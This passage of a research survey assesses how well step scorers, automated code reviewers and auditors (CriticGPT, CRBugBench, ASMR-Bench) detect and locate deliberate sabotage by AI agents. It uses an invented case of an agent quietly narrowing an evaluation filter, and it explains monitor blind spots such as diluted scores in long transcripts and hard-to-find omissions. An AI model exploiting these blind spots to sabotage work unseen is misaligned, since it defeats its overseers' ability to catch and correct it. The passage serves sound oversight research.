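A scorer can also do better if it is given the later steps. When Zhang, Jiao and colleagues withheld those steps from their model, it found the first error in 49.2% of cases and marked the wrong step in 37.6%. With the later steps, it marked the wrong step in 15.7%. Many of the steps it had wrongly marked were detours that looked like errors at first but turned out to be useful. However, the model can't score a step this way until the solution has been finished, or at least continued. A monitor that waits for the jump at step 90 before judging the edit at step 61 can help with an investigation, but it can't stop the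 edit as it happens.

### Scores for single tokens

Developers train ordinary reward models on pairs of answers, one better than the other, and use only the score at the last token. But the model produces a number at every token, so in principle a reviewer could read these numbers as a running score and look for a sudden drop.

In practice, a standard reward model's scores before the final token are mostly noise. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) gave reward models of various sizes the first half of each of two answers and checked whether they preferred the one that was better overall. Standard models were right 48% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Nikulkov then added two penalties during training, one for scores that differ from the final score and one for large differences in score between neighbouring tokens. The largest model's accuracy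 on half-answers rose from 60.1% to 88.9%, with no loss of accuracy on complete answers.

In one example, a model lists the first ten Fibonacci numbers but writes 10 instead of 8. The improved reward model's score drops sharply at the wrong number, then partly recovers over the correct numbers that follow. A reviewer should therefore look for the largest drop, because the score can be high again well after the error.

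These scores predict how the finished answer will be rated, so an edit that would fool the final judge should not lower them. This makes them doubtful evidence of sabotage. They also find errors much less accurately than scores learned from step labels. An 8B model that Nikulkov trained on final answers scored 44.9 on ProcessBench, compared with 78.3 for the far larger Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B.

Token scores can also come from probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. A developer could run a probe at every token and highlight the stretches with high values. Naagarajan and Streif's detector of silent failures also used activations, but it classified whole runs.

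Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision*, test a related method for locating weak steps in the output of mixture-of-experts models. These models contain many small subnetworks and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Deng and colleagues treat the model as confident when the router concentrates its probability on the subnetworks it picks. They score each step by averaging this concentration over its tokens, with extra weight on the beginning of the step, and subtracting a penalty if the concentration varies a lot. The model then rewrites the solution from the step with the lowest score.

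In 13 of 18 comparisons, small classifiers using the router's signals predicted bad steps better than classifiers using the model's output probabilities. But the labels for "bad" came from other process reward models, so the comparisons partly measure agreement between automatic scorers. On three fairly small models, rewriting from the weakest step improved average accuracy by 1.2 to 1.9 percentage points over the best competing method.

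The method has two weaknesses for detecting sabotage. It compares each step only with other steps in the same solution, so it finds a weakest step in every solution, even if nothing is wrong. It also looks for low confidence, but an agent that deliberately narrows a filter may be entirely confident about the edit. A probe for deception would have to learn from examples of deception with labels precise enough to show which tokens were deceptive.

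### Turning many scores into one verdict

A team that scores every token may still want one verdict on the whole text, and that verdict can depend on how the team combines the scores. Subtracting each of the six earlier step scores from 1 gives error probabilities of 0.03, 0.06, 0.09, 0.58, 0.39 and 0.62. Their maximum is 0.62 and their mean is 0.30. With a threshold of 0.5, the solution counts as faulty if the team uses the maximum but sound if it uses the mean.

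The differences grow with length. Suppose a monitor gives ordinary tokens a suspicion score of 0.02 and the 20 tokens of a harmful edit a score of 0.95. Another 10,000-token text is harmless but contains one odd token, such as an unusual file name, that scores 0.96.

| Way of combining the scores | Harmful edit in 100 tokens | Harmful edit in 10,000 tokens | Harmless text with one odd token |
|---|---|---|---|
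| Maximum | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Mean | 0.21 | 0.022 | 0.020 |
| Minimum | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Softmax-weighted mean | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Highest mean over 20 neighbouring tokens | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.07 |

Taking the mean of the token scores almost hides the edit in the long text, while taking the maximum ranks the harmless text as the most suspicious. The minimum is useless here because it is the score of the least suspicious token. If the scores measured soundness instead of suspicion, the maximum would be useless for the same reason, and the minimum would pick out the worst token.

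Jia and colleagues use the softmax-weighted mean, in which higher scores count for more:

combined score = Σ *w*ₜ*p*ₜ, where *w*ₜ is proportional to e^(*p*ₜ/α)

The result is close to the maximum when α is small and close to the mean when α is large. Even at the table's α = 0.2, ordinary tokens dilute the harmful edit in the long text, so a developer who chose α on short solutions would have to choose it again for transcripts.

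Averaging over short spans and then taking the maximum works best in this example because it requires several suspicious tokens close together. This is partly because the span is exactly as long as the edit. If the harm lay in a single changed character, the average would dilute it. The method would also miss damage spread over distant edits.

How scores are combined also affects what the scorer learns. When Jia and colleagues trained a scorer using the maximum, it soon gave meaningful scores only after the last step. The scorer could predict from the full solution whether the answer was right, so it could do well in training without locating anything. The weighted mean helped prevent this by giving every step some influence on the result.

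*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) rejects a proof if any of several checks flags any step. Under this rule, every extra check adds a chance of a false alarm, as every extra window does when a transcript is split. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) instead has an agent re-examine each flagged step before rejecting the proof. This should reduce false alarms, but the agent could also drop a correct flag if the argument for a bad step is persuasive.

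### From mathematics to agents

A mathematical step either follows from the earlier steps or it doesn't, and for some problems a program can check this. But an agent's step can be valid given the earlier steps and still do harm. In the invented case, the narrowed filter is correct code that runs without errors, but it is harmful because the team wanted to count the failed cases. The earlier steps may not contain that fact, so a scorer that checks only whether step 61 follows from steps 1 to 60 could reasonably approve it.

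Fan and colleagues tested how well models score the steps of agents that search the web, call tools and serve customers. People labelled 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs as helpful, neutral or harmful to the task. The neutral label is needed because agents often have to experiment, and a failed search is not necessarily a mistake. After an error, every later step that depends on it also counts as harmful until the agent corrects it or moves on to something unrelated.

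The best of 20 models, Gemini 3 Flash Preview with extended reasoning, labelled 81.6% of the steps correctly, but it correctly identified the first error, or recognized that there was none, in only 65.8% of runs. The runs were short, averaging 3 to 16 agent steps depending on the task and outcome. Like the weaker scorers in mathematics, the models tended to approve too many steps. They had particular trouble with neutral steps, whose value often became clear only later.

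Training on mathematics transfers to agent transcripts to some extent. The 14B model from Zhang, Jiao and colleagues was trained only on mathematical solutions, yet it found the earliest error in 54.0% of failed agent runs on a benchmark of household tasks, online shopping and research questions. A prompted search method using the older GPT-4.1 found 45.0%, and asking GPT-4.1 directly found 28.0%. Chi and Wang had less success with transfer from logic to mathematics, although those subjects are much closer. Training an 8B model on 20,000 logic examples raised its ProcessBench score from 4.1 to 19.2, which is still very low.

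Training a model on the kind of work it will score seems to help more. Fan and colleagues trained a model on 800 of their labelled agent runs, and its accuracy on steps from the other 200 rose from 55.3% to 74.6%. For code, *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) trains a separate scorer for agents that write tests to expose bugs, because most existing scorers were trained on mathematics or general reasoning. The new scorer classified 77.1% of human-verified steps correctly.

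All of these scorers were trained on honest errors. These errors often come with signs of confusion, such as a misread tool output or a repeated failed command, that a saboteur's edit would lack. Training on labelled examples of sabotaged steps would help, but the scorer would also need the user's instructions and the later consequences of each step as input, because these often determine whether a valid edit is harmful.

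## Finding the faulty lines in a code change

An overseer can look for the harm in the code change instead of the transcript. In the invented case, that means finding one altered line among 600. Companies sell automated reviewers that comment on particular lines, and researchers have tested such reviewers on many real pull requests. Almost all of these tests use accidental bugs or security flaws, not sabotage.

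### What an automated reviewer does

A current automated reviewer is itself an agent. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, give it a copy of the repository, the title and description of the pull request, and the diff, without telling it that there is a bug. It writes a list of findings, with the most serious first. A good review of the invented change might go like this:

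1. The reviewer reads the diff and notices that the filter's condition now selects fewer cases.
2. It suspects that the condition drops failed cases as well as crashed ones.
3. It searches the repository for the code that gives each case its status, and finds that the new condition does exclude failed cases.
4. It runs the old and new filters on ten cases, three of which the model under test failed. The old filter returns ten cases and the new one seven.
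5. It attaches a comment to the altered line that explains the problem and suggests a fix.

In practice, reviewers spend most of their time on the first three steps. Claude Opus 5 ran code in 9.7% of its turns and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.9%, and they spent most of the other turns reading and searching. Claude Opus 5's reviews were also longer, with half ending by turn 35, compared with turn 17 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

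### Planted bugs and CriticGPT

OpenAI's CriticGPT was an earlier and much simpler reviewer. It read a question and the code ChatGPT had written in reply, then wrote comments, each attached to a quoted part of the code. Training and testing it required code with known bugs, so McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues paid contractors to plant some (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024).

A contractor edited the code to add a subtle bug and described it as if they had caught it in a review. In one example, a function that should create several separate lists instead returns the same list several times, so a change to one changes them all. The contractor also had to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, although the researchers did not strictly enforce this. Contractors who could see the description of the bug then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether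 each critique pointed it out. They separately rated whether the critique missed other serious problems, invented problems or complained about trivial ones.

By this measure, both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more planted bugs than contractors reviewing the code themselves. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code and could run it. But the models also reported more nonexistent bugs than people did. Critiques with more comments were more likely to catch the planted bug, but also more likely to include a false one.

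These planted bugs resemble sabotage more closely than most test faults do, because someone introduced them on purpose and tried to get them past a reviewer. People also found them harder to catch than bugs that occurred naturally in ChatGPT's code, so results on natural bugs may overstate how well reviewers would do against sabotage. But the code was short and in a single piece. McAleese and colleagues did not study bugs spread over many lines, and CriticGPT could not look at other files.

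### Useful comments and missed defects

To test reviewers on real pull requests, *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) takes its known bugs from SWE-Bench, a collection of real software problems with the code changes that fixed them. The team traces the repaired lines back to the pull request that last touched them and asks a reviewer to check that earlier pull request. Claude Opus 4.5 first removes problems that a more careful review could not have prevented, and the team keeps only cases that trace back to a single pull request. This leaves 584 cases, and the published results cover a more carefully checked subset of 174.

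Each case has one known, accidental defect. The main score is the known-defect detection rate, which is recall under another name:

detection rate = cases in which at least one comment identifies the known defect / all cases

The second score covers everything the reviewer wrote:

usefulness rate = (comments on the known defect + other valid comments) / all comments

Pereira and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS 20B in two set-ups, one where the model reviewed the diff in a single attempt and one where it then criticized and revised its review. The models could not open other files or run code in either set-up. Pereira and colleagues also tested Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google whose underlying model is not public. Three other models judged the review comments.

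The best systems, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, both with self-criticism, found 33.7% and 33.0% of the defects. They found 48.8% and 45.8% of the most severe ones. Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1% of all the known defects (about 14 of 174), although 78.0% of its comments were useful.

These two figures are compatible because one is a share of defects and the other a share of comments. Suppose a reviewer of the invented change makes five comments. It correctly points out a confusing variable name, a duplicated function, a missing log message and an unhandled empty file, and its fifth comment is wrong. Its usefulness rate is 80% even though it missed the filter, because defects that the reviewer never mentions don't affect the rate.

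A team that wants help with ordinary code might reasonably buy such a reviewer. For a team worried about sabotage, the usefulness rate is nearly irrelevant, because a reviewer can make plenty of useful comments on 599 lines of mostly honest code without finding the sabotage. The detection rate doesn't count other real bugs the reviewer finds, but it does measure whether the reviewer finds a particular known fault.

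### Scores of newer reviewers

*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) reports that four review tools, including Claude Code and Codex, identified about 40% of its issues in early 2026. Yang and colleagues found much higher rates with newer models on their benchmark, CRBugBench, which has 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects. A human reviewer caught the bug before the merge in half of them, and somebody reported it afterwards in the other half. Three models judge by majority vote whether a comment describes the known bug.

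The table shows the share of bugs found, averaged over both halves, depending on how many comments someone reads:

| Model | First comment | First three | First five | First ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 42% | 63% | 72% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 55% | 58% | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 54% | 57% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36% | 47% | 48% | 48% |

Claude Opus 5 found 71.9% of the bugs in its first five comments, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier. Its lead was only about 6 percentage points when counting just the first comment. Claude Opus 5 wrote about six comments per review and Claude Opus 4.6 about two, so part of the improvement comes from making more attempts. The benchmark does not measure how many of the extra comments were wrong. Reviews averaged ten minutes and $2.97, a small computing cost that does not include the time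 someone spends reading the comments.

Bugs are still harder to find in large changes. A one-standard-deviation increase in the log of the diff's size multiplied the odds of finding the bug by 0.59, which would lower a 72% success rate to about 60%. The odds were 2.6 times as high for bugs visible in the diff as for those that required knowledge of other code or a test run. Performance also dropped by as much as 25.5% on 800 pull requests from two large private codebases, where only 22.8% of the bugs were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects.

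The fault in the invented change would probably be harder than average to find. The diff has 600 lines, while the median in CRBugBench is 189, and the altered condition looks wrong only to someone who knows what the status values mean. Yang and colleagues also saw reviewers trust misleading descriptions and code comments, which is a greater concern when the author is trying to deceive. *PRWeaver* (2026) points out that most evaluations of code reviewers assume the author might make mistakes but means no harm.

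### Giving a reviewer more text or letting it look

Two studies seem to disagree about whether a reviewer should see more than the diff. In *SWE-PRBench*, Kumar (2026) tested eight models on 100 pull requests, checking their findings against the issues human reviewers had raised. With only the diff and a short summary of it, the models found 21% to 31% of the issues according to the per-model results, or 15% to 31% according to the abstract. Kumar then added code from the changed and related files, and finally the outlines of tests. All eight models did worse with the extra text. Claude Sonnet 4.6's overall score, which combines detection with precision and other qualities, fell from 0.190 to 0.135 and then to 0.122.

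*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports that GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could use the whole repository and run code. Programmers judged its comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. With the diff alone, GPT-5 still found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. Training the model specifically for code review improved the results further.

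The simplest explanation would be that pasting in text distracts a reviewer, whereas letting it fetch text helps. Some evidence supports this. *AACR-Bench* (2026) identifies irrelevant code from automatic retrieval as a significant cause of wrong review comments. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites an older benchmark on which models fixed fewer software problems when given more retrieved text. A reviewer that does its own searching can start from a suspicion and read only what would confirm or refute it.

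But Kumar's experiment is a weak test of what repository access would add. Kumar likens the richest prompt to a reviewer working with the whole repository, yet that prompt was only about 2,500 tokens long, compared with 2,000 for the basic version. The prompts gave the diff 800 to 1,200 tokens and showed at most four changed files. The median pull request in the dataset changed six, so some of the issues may have been in code the models never saw. The extra code supplied as context also came from before the change, so a model could mistake the old version of a function for the current one.

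Kumar attributes the decline to models' difficulty in telling changed lines from unchanged ones, particularly because scores fell most on issues that depend on surrounding code. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on these issues dropped from 0.22 to 0.10. The outdated code could explain this equally well, since an old copy of a file is most likely to mislead a model when it has to judge how a change interacts with the rest of that file.

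OpenAI's comparison has a different weakness. It adds repository access and code execution at the same time, so readers can't tell which one helped. OpenAI also sells the reviewer and gives the results mainly as charts. Another finding from the same work is less prominent but may matter more for overseeing agents. GPT-5.1-Codex found fewer of the known bugs in code written by Codex than in code written by people, and the gap widened when the model had less time to think. The author and the reviewer were the same underlying model, so they may have shared some blind spots.

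Results across benchmarks suggest that weaker models gain little from having access to the repository and being able to run code. GPT-5-mini found 33.7% of the defects in CR-Bench-v2 from the diff alone. With that access, it found 33.4% of the CRBugBench bugs that people had reported after the merge, which are the kind most similar to the defects in CR-Bench-v2. The comparison is rough, because Pereira and colleagues had tried to remove bugs that a review could not have prevented. Still, it suggests that much of the rise from about 33% to 72% comes from stronger models and not just from access.

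Stronger models also benefit from a prompt that encourages them to explore. In Yang and colleagues' tests, such a prompt raised detection by up to 5.8% and increased cost by 10%. Using several agents raised detection by 4.7% but cost more than five times as much. The prompt also asked for more comprehensive findings, so some of the gain may again come from extra comments.

Reviewers cannot find some faults from the diff alone. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) describes a flaw in Wasmtime, a program that runs WebAssembly code. A changed function expects one kind of table number, but existing code elsewhere still passes it another kind, so a reviewer has to read the calling code to see the flaw.

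How the model receives the text therefore probably matters less than whether the text is current and relevant to the suspicion. A better experiment would record which files a successful reviewer opens, then paste those files into the prompt of the same model without tools. If the model still found the bug, that would suggest tools help by letting it choose what to read. None of these studies made that comparison.

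### Blocking a change for the wrong reason

An automated reviewer can correctly reject a change while pointing to the wrong problem, just as a monitor can correctly flag a transcript but name the wrong step. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a change that let users supply the identifier of a saved run. Existing code did not check which project the run belonged to, so a user could reach other people's projects. A reviewer blocked the change, but only because of an unrelated problem with how the program displayed secrets. Fixing that problem would have left the serious flaw in place.

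Chen and colleagues measured how often this happens by specifying, for each test case, which flaw the reviewer had to name and what evidence it had to cite. They compared CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial reviewer, with their own system, PRGuard, on 31 changes. These consist of 19 incomplete security fixes and 12 previously unknown flaws from real projects. All 31 are labeled malicious in the benchmark, but there is no sign that anyone introduced the flaws deliberately.

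| | CodeRabbit | PRGuard with DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked the change | 24 of 31 | 22 of 31 |
| Named the real flaw | 16 of 31 | 22 of 31 |
| Blocked it, named the flaw and gave the evidence | 16 of 31 | 19 of 31 |

CodeRabbit therefore failed to identify the flaw in at least a third of the changes it judged correctly. It named the flaw in 16 of 24 cases where the evidence was in the files the change touched, but in none of the 7 where the evidence was elsewhere. Verdicts were also right much more often than diagnoses when the fault was a missing check rather than a wrong line.

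PRGuard works in fixed stages. A program first collects code related to the change, such as functions that call the changed code and similar functions that perform a security check. The model then describes the change, proposes possible flaws and tests each one against the collected code in a separate pass. It can request missing definitions by name. A fixed rule blocks the change only if the evidence supports a flaw. This process is closer to supplying text than to letting the model explore freely, so carefully selected text may help after all.

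PRGuard's advantage over CodeRabbit is less certain than the table suggests. An earlier run of PRGuard had found the 12 unknown flaws, so those cases favour it. On the other 19 changes, the published counts imply that both systems named the real flaw 12 times.

A review tool can also identify the right flaw but fail to block the change. PRGuard with DeepSeek identified the right flaw in all 37 cases where the researchers had removed a security protection directly in the diff, but it blocked only 33 of those changes. An overseer who looked only at verdicts would have missed four correct warnings.

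### From suspicious code to exact lines

Most of these scores measure whether a comment describes the right bug, not whether it marks the right line. Research on security vulnerabilities measures location more directly, though often only to the nearest file. *Antares* (2026) presents small models that search a repository for the files with a given type of weakness. The largest, with 3 billion parameters, performs almost as well as GPT-5.5, and the models cost less than $0.002 per task. In the invented case, finding the right file would narrow the search from 12 files to one, which could still contain many changed lines.

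Line-level results are much weaker. In *Beyond Refusal* (2026), Gemma and Qwen models averaged an F1 of only 2% to 4% when the lines they marked were compared with those labelled vulnerable. *X-LocVul* (2026) warns that a model that recognizes a vulnerable function may not be able to locate the vulnerable line.

Pintore, Piras and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Line-Level Localization Ability of Learning-Based Code Vulnerability Detection Models*, looked for the reason in three small models trained to classify functions as vulnerable or safe. They estimated how much each line contributed to the verdict, on a scale from 0 to 1, and compared this with the true lines:

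alignment = Σ min(*r*ₗ, *g*ₗ) / Σ max(*r*ₗ, *g*ₗ)

Here *r*ₗ is the contribution of line *l*, and *g*ₗ is 1 if the line is vulnerable and 0 if it isn't. Perfect agreement gives 1. Two of the models had F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.93 for their verdicts, but their alignment was only about 0.08 to 0.12.

In one function, the vulnerable line uses `strcpy`, a command that can copy more text than the destination can hold. The model correctly classified the function as vulnerable but gave more weight to other lines, including one that used the related command `memcpy`. Of the 10,018 vulnerable functions in its training dataset, 766 contained `memcpy` and 36 contained `strcpy`. The model had probably learned that `memcpy` often appears in vulnerable code, without learning what makes code vulnerable.

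The alignment figures make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Suppose a function has 20 lines, and the model gives the one vulnerable line a contribution of 1 and each of the others 0.3. The vulnerable line ranks first, but the alignment is only 1 / (1 + 19 × 0.3), or about 0.15. A low score therefore doesn't prove that the top-ranked line is wrong, although it can be. About 40% of the vulnerable functions were also too long for the models, which were given only the beginning, possibly without the faulty line.

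A vulnerability's position in a file can also affect whether a model finds it. *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization* (Sovrano, Bauer and Bacchelli, 2025) gave whole files to six models from 2023 and 2024 and asked for a line with a particular type of vulnerability. An answer counted as correct if the real fix changed that line. GPT-4o found 57% of one common type and 31% of another, and it was more likely to miss vulnerabilities late in a file.

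Large files might differ from small ones in other ways, so the researchers also moved the same vulnerable code through a file in steps of 500 characters and filled the rest with other code from the same project. The models still did worst near the end of long files. In the tests on long transcripts, monitors did worst in the middle, so we can't assume that models will generally read any one position carefully. Splitting files into smaller pieces raised recall by more than 37% on average, but each extra piece is another chance for a false alarm. All six models are old, and current ones may not have the same weakness.

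### Starting from a crash

The best line-level result comes from a system that begins with evidence that something went wrong. Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *From Trace to Line*, built an agent called T2L for flaws that make a program crash. It works through the following steps:

1. It divides the repository into pieces, usually one function each.
2. It runs the program with tools that detect memory errors, reproduces the crash and records which functions were active at the time.
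3. A model reads this record and lists suspicious lines with a confidence level for each.
4. The agent retrieves the code around those lines and asks the model again, which may add new suspects.
5. It can also follow several lines of reasoning in parallel and merge their lists.

Xi and colleagues tested the agent on 50 accidental vulnerabilities in real C and C++ projects. With Qwen3 Next 80B, it found 54.8% of the faulty lines, and with GPT-5 it flagged the right piece of code in 58.0% of cases. The basic version, without steps 4 and 5, found only 5.9% of the lines with Qwen and 41.7% with GPT-5. When the researchers removed the part that analyses the crash, GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet found nothing.

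The 54.8% measures recall, and the paper does not report how many lines the agent marked wrongly. Part of the gain from merging several lists may come simply from marking more code. In the paper's worked example, the agent compares its suspected lines with the true fix between rounds. If those comparisons influenced later guesses, the score would be higher than a user without the true fix could expect.

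A crash is a much stronger clue than a reviewer of possible sabotage usually has. Even among these 50 cases, the agent did worst where the crash left little evidence, and its basic version flagged the right code in at most 25% of those. The invented pipeline does not crash, so T2L would have no trace to follow. The closest substitute would be a case that the old pipeline scores and the new one skips. Following that case through the code would lead to the filter, but somebody would first have to think of comparing the two pipelines.

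## Auditing research code for design choices and omissions

Research code can run correctly and still give a misleading result, because the result also depends on choices such as how much data to use and what to compare. Auditing Sabotage Bench (ASMR-Bench) tests whether auditors can find bad choices that someone made on purpose. Most tests of code reviewers use accidental bugs, so this is the most direct test of locating deliberate sabotage in code.

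Eric Gan and colleagues built the benchmark in 2026 from nine machine-learning codebases. Each has an honest version, which reproduces a main finding of a published paper, and one or two sabotaged versions, which lead to a different conclusion. One of the papers is about subliminal learning, where a model picks up a preference, such as a liking for owls, from number sequences written by another model with that preference. The sabotaged code uses other animals and a tenth as much training data, and the effect disappears. This code has no bug in the usual sense, so an auditor has to realize that these choices could change the result.

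### Probabilities and ranked fixes

An auditor receives the paper and a codebase that has a 50% chance of being sabotaged. The auditor then gives a probability of sabotage and a ranked list of five proposed fixes. The probabilities measure detection and the fixes measure localization.

The detection score is the AUROC, the same measure as the AUC that Pramod and colleagues used for transcripts. It is the chance that a randomly chosen sabotaged codebase gets a higher probability of sabotage than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting as half, so random guessing scores 0.5.

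Suppose an auditor assigns sabotage probabilities of 80% and 40% to two sabotaged codebases, and 60% and 30% to two honest ones. The sabotaged codebase has the higher probability in three of the four possible pairs of one sabotaged and one honest codebase, so the AUROC is 0.75.

The top-k fix rate is the share of sabotaged codebases for which one of the auditor's first *k* fixes removes the sabotage. If the right fix is third on the list, the codebase counts towards the top-5 rate but not the top-1 rate.

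| Auditor | AUROC | Top-1 fix rate | Top-5 fix rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.77 | 42% | 53% |
| People assisted by language models | 0.68 | 38% | 54% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro outperformed the other two models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The human auditors had two hours, including 15 minutes to read the paper, and started with an audit by GPT-5.2. They said that two hours was not much and that they relied heavily on models to understand the code, so their scores don't measure unaided human ability. Both Gemini and the human auditors could run experiments.

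An AUROC of 0.77 is well above chance but too low for routine screening. If the probabilities for honest and sabotaged codebases followed bell curves of equal width, an auditor with this AUROC and a false positive rate of 2% would catch only about 16% of sabotaged codebases.

The fix rates also don't account for the work of checking wrong suggestions. If half the codebases are sabotaged, an auditor who always proposes five fixes and has a top-5 rate of 53% makes about 19 proposals for every codebase repaired. Checking that many proposals may be acceptable for a few important projects, but would be a lot of work if every project were audited this way.

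### Why omissions are hardest to find

Auditors located logic errors much more often than poor design choices. Gemini's five proposed fixes included the right one for nearly every logic error, but for four of the design sabotages, every auditor's five fixes included the right one less than 20% of the time. The benchmark's developers think the hardest design sabotages to find are omissions, where the code and its description leave out a choice that matters to the result.

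The invented evaluation pipeline could have any of these faults:

| Fault | In the invented pipeline | What the auditor has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Logic error | The filter drops failed cases | What the status values mean |
| Poor design choice | The pipeline scores 50 cases out of 5,000 | Whether 50 cases are enough |
| Omission | The pipeline never repeats a case | That scores vary between runs |

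An auditor can check the logic error against the rest of the code. The number 50 is also on a particular line, but whether it is a bad choice depends on how large a difference the team wants to measure. The omission has no faulty line, so the auditor has to know what a good evaluation would contain and notice what is missing.

Research on ordinary bugs has long had the same problem. *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization* (2016), a survey, reports that about 30% of the real faults in a standard collection called Defects4J involve omitted code. Researchers usually label such a fault by marking the line after the place where the fix adds code. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization in Python Programs* (2023) also marks the line before that place, but says how to label omissions is unresolved. Marking neighbouring lines works tolerably well for a missing check inside a function, but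 less well for a missing experiment, which could go in several places or in a new file.

Models may also be particularly bad at noticing missing text. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models an original text and a copy with some lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. On pull requests, the best model had an F1 of only 40.0. When three models were asked to find inserted lines instead, all scored at least 86.2. This comparison exaggerates the difference, though, because the inserted lines came from Harry Potter and would stand out in code.

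In a second, more convincing experiment, Fu and colleagues put a "missing line" marker at each gap, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on pull requests rose from 35.7 to 64.9. They suggest that a model's attention mechanism has nothing to attend to where text is missing, and that the marker gives it something. An auditor can't use these markers, because placing them requires knowing where the gaps are. The models tested date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

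### Turning an omission into a list of checks

A more practical remedy is to list what should be there and check each item. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested this on medical consultation notes. They compared each correct note with a version containing one error and measured how often a model scored the flawed version lower. Across eight simple ways of setting up the model, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omitted ones, where 0.5 is chance.

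Fox and colleagues then had a model list the facts established in the consultation and look for each one in the note. With these instructions in a single prompt, the model flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions, missing nearly two thirds of them, and 6.2% of the complete notes. The best of the simple methods that gave a score flagged 8.3% and 6.5%, respectively. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because only the new prompt allowed the model to reason at length.

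People may not have the same trouble with omissions. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages caught omissions about as often as factual errors, though they missed most of both.

Auditors can check research code against the paper that describes it. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collected 92 real mismatches between papers and their code, none of them presented as deliberate. The best models found 46.7% of them. Across these and a larger set of planted mismatches, models were best at noticing when the code lacked a step that the paper described, and worst at noticing when the code did something important that the paper didn't mention.

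This is consistent with the finding that omissions are hardest to find, because the difficulty depends on whether the paper mentions the missing step. An auditor can search the code for repetition if the paper says that the researchers ran every test five times, but has to think of it without help if neither the paper nor the code mentions it. Sabotage by omission is therefore probably easier to find when somebody other than the agent has written a detailed plan for the project beforehand.

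Auditors can also make their own lists of what to look for. In *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*, Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026) assigned many agents to investigate one kind of sabotage each on Auditing Sabotage Bench. The AUROC was about 0.09 higher than with a single judge, which is within the noise on such a small benchmark. Having models debate whether the code was sabotaged helped little or not at all.

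The transcript can also reveal some omissions. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) examines research by AI systems. Its classifier detected four kinds of flaw at close to chance when it saw only the finished paper, but did much better with the logs and code. If an agent runs ten experiments and reports only the best one, the other nine are missing from the paper but present in the log. The log is less useful if the agent never ran the necessary experiment.

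### Honest flaws that look like sabotage

Real research code contains bugs, odd patterns and questionable decisions that nobody intended as sabotage. The benchmark's developers call these benign distractors. The distractors make auditors more suspicious of honest codebases and take up places on the list of fixes. If three of them look worse than the sabotage, the right fix can rank fourth at best, and if five do, it drops off the list.

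An auditor could fill all five places with genuine discrepancies and still miss the sabotage. Baumgärtner and Gurevych looked closely at 20 papers on language and computer vision and counted 129 mismatches between the papers and their code, excluding minor ones. That is more than six per paper, but other papers may have fewer, because these were chosen from a dataset of known mismatches.

Auditors reacted to the distractors differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and the human auditors were too suspicious and mostly gave probabilities above 50%. Gemini flagged nearly everything and often gave a probability above 90% or below 20%, despite instructions to be more moderate. Claude Opus 4.6 tended to treat the oddities as reasonable decisions, and most of its probabilities were below 50%, even when its list contained the correct fix.

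A consistent tendency of this kind does not affect the AUROC, which depends only on the order of the probabilities. A team could test Claude Opus 4.6 on known cases and set a lower threshold for it. But the human auditors differed in this tendency, which lowers the AUROC when researchers pool their answers. Suppose one auditor gives an honest codebase a 70% probability of sabotage and a sabotaged one 80%, while another gives 20% and 30%. Each ranks the two correctly and has an AUROC of 1. Their pooled answers have an AUROC of 0.75, because the first auditor's honest codebase ranks above the second auditor's sabotaged one.

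This may partly explain why people had a lower AUROC than Gemini but nearly the same fix rates. Pooling doesn't affect fixes, because each one either removes the sabotage or doesn't. Some of the detection gap may therefore come from how people use probabilities rather than from what they noticed in the code.

Distractors also make false alarms harder to interpret. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) tested Dong's own auditing system on scientific work and found real defects in some items that were supposed to be clean. An auditor that flags an honest codebase may therefore have found a real flaw and be wrong only in calling it sabotage.

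An auditor's instructions also affect what it flags. Dong's auditor read each piece of scientific code eight times. When the prompt presented the whole research problem as the task, the auditor flagged 68.7% of the correct pieces at least once, partly because a piece that handled one step did not solve the whole problem. Naming each piece's own step as the task reduced this to 36.0%, but the share of defective pieces flagged also fell, from 87.7% to 72.8%.

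### Understanding, locating and recognizing

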